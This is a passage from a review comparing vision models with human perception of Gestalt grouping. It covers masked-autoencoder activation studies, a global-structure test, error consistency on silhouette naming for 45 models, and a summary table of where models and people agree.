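*From Local Cues to Global Percepts* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study by some of the researchers who tested how masked autoencoders fill gaps, makes broader claims about Gestalt principles. The researchers displayed a masked autoencoder's activity as colours, with similar colours for patches with similar activity. The triangle in a Kanizsa figure stood out from its background only when the corners lined up. Dots along a curve had much the same colour as the gaps between them, and squares that were close together shared a colour. In pictures with a convex and a concave region, the convex region had the colour associated with figures in photographs.

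These pictures suggest closure, good continuation, proximity and convexity, but each claim is based on a few examples that the researchers judged by eye. They have broader evidence for a general separation of figure and ground. Across 1,495 photographs, the main direction of variation in the network's activity separated objects from backgrounds. A ConvNeXt trained to predict hidden parts of images showed the same separation, so the separation does not require a transformer.

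Li and colleagues also measured sensitivity to overall structure. Each trial contained a photograph and two synthetic images with the same local textures in a disordered layout. They made the synthetic images by matching Gram matrices, as in style transfer. Thirty-two people saw the three images for 0.8 seconds and chose the one that looked most different. A network's choice was the image whose final activity vector was least similar to the other two.

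Masked autoencoders and CLIP did better than people, while most networks trained on labels did worse. Further training on labels lowered the scores of networks that had done well. Keeping only the most active 20% of units raised one such network's score from 69.8% to 94.6%. But in experiments by Doshi and colleagues, methods of this kind barely improved recognition of object anagrams, so the two tests probably measure different abilities.

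A network could choose the photograph without grouping anything, because the two synthetic images share a disordered look that the photograph lacks. Li and colleagues accept that the test does not examine the Gestalt principles directly and is only correlationally linked to them. Its ranking of networks also conflicts with the dot experiment's. DINOv2 scored well below the masked autoencoders on this test, but it was better than one of them at predicting which dots people would find easy to group. Evidently, one network can be more sensitive than another to a disordered layout but worse at representing which patches belong together.

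### Comparing the errors of 45 models with people's

*More Accurate, Less Human* (Athreya and Malladi, 2026) compared 45 models with people on four tasks, using human data from earlier studies. Fifteen of the models were networks that turn images into vectors, and the other 30 answer questions about images in words. One task was to sort 80 filled black silhouettes, taken from experiments by Geirhos and colleagues, into 16 categories.

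For the silhouettes, Athreya and Malladi measured error consistency (κ), as Wolff and colleagues did for blurred images, but they compared each model with a group of ten people. They therefore used the proportion of the group that named each silhouette correctly. Suppose two models each name three of four silhouettes correctly:

| Silhouette | People who were right | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
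| Duck | 90% | right | wrong |
| Car | 90% | right | right |
| Bottle | 90% | right | right |
| Oven | 10% | wrong | right |

Both models are right 75% of the time, and people are right 70% of the time on average. By chance, a model and a randomly chosen person would both be right or both be wrong on 0.75 × 0.7 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 60% of the silhouettes. Model A actually agrees with people in this sense 90% of the time, because it fails only on the oven, which most people also miss. Its error consistency is

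κ = (0.9 − 0.6) / (1 − 0.6) = 0.75.

Model B agrees with people only 50% of the time, so its κ is (0.5 − 0.6) / (1 − 0.6) = −0.25. The two models are equally accurate, but only model A tends to make errors on the same silhouettes as people.

People named 71.9% of the silhouettes correctly, and 34 of the 45 models did better. But the test had only 80 silhouettes, so the 95% confidence intervals of most of these 34 models included the human score. The average error consistency between two people was 0.489. Only four models had a higher error consistency with people: Claude Opus 4.6 (0.589), GPT-5.4 (0.536), GPT-5.5 (0.510) and GPT-5.4 Pro (0.493). SigLIP was more accurate than Claude Opus 4.6 (83.8% compared with 77.5%), but its error consistency was only 0.365.

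People also differed from one another. When Athreya and Malladi compared each person with the other nine, the scores ranged from 0.313 to 0.616. 34 models (not the same 34) were at least as consistent with the group as its least typical member. The four highest model scores therefore lie within the human range, as do the scores of many other models. Geirhos and colleagues published their experiment years earlier, so the silhouettes may also have been in the large models' training data.

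The other three tasks concerned grouping by similarity. In two of them, the model chose the odd one out from three coloured marks or three photographed objects. In the third, it counted the differently coloured groups of points in a chart. This last task had no human answers to individual images.

A model's rank on one task only weakly predicted its rank on another, with correlations between 0.15 and 0.62. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest error consistency on silhouettes but matched people's choice of the odd object only 40.4% of the time, while always choosing the same position would have achieved 39%. Among the networks that produce vectors, DINOv2 matched people best on colours and CLIP matched them best on objects. Results from one grouping task are therefore little reason to call a model human-like in general.

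### Whether filled silhouettes test closure

Athreya and Malladi treat silhouette recognition as a test of closure, which they define as the perceptual completion of incomplete structures. But a filled silhouette has an unbroken outline, so there is nothing to complete.

A model can classify a silhouette without using its whole outline. The CNNs that Baker and colleagues tested gave scrambled silhouettes the same labels as intact ones, presumably because stretches of the contour were enough. So neither high accuracy nor human-like errors on silhouettes is evidence that a model uses closure. Comparing a closed ring of segments with an open S-shaped curve would be a better test, provided people and models judged the same images.

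### Where models and people agree

The table combines these results with those on contour joining. A direct comparison is one in which people and models did the same task on the same kind of image.

| Principle or task | Direct comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Surroundedness | No | All 25 ViTs favour the surrounded region, which is also the usual human preference |
| Convexity | No | Most ViTs favour the convex region, but much less reliably |
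| Parallelism | No | Unclear, because a rule based on area explains most of the scores |
| Symmetry as a cue to the figure | No | No clear preference in ViTs, and disputed evidence for people |
| Proximity | No | Only a few activation pictures from a masked autoencoder |
| Closure | No | Silhouettes do not test it, and activation pictures only suggest it |
| Good continuation | Yes | AlexNet agrees with people after training on gentle curves, but diverges after training on a wide range of curves |
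| Same object or different objects | Yes | DINOv3 shows the main human effects but predicts reaction times only partly |
| Naming silhouettes | Yes | Many models are as accurate as people, but only four match the average consistency between two people |
| Similarity of colours | Yes | The best model matches people's choice 77% of the time, while several do no better than guessing |
| Similarity of objects | Yes | The best model matches people's choice 56% of the time, compared with 86% when people repeat the test |
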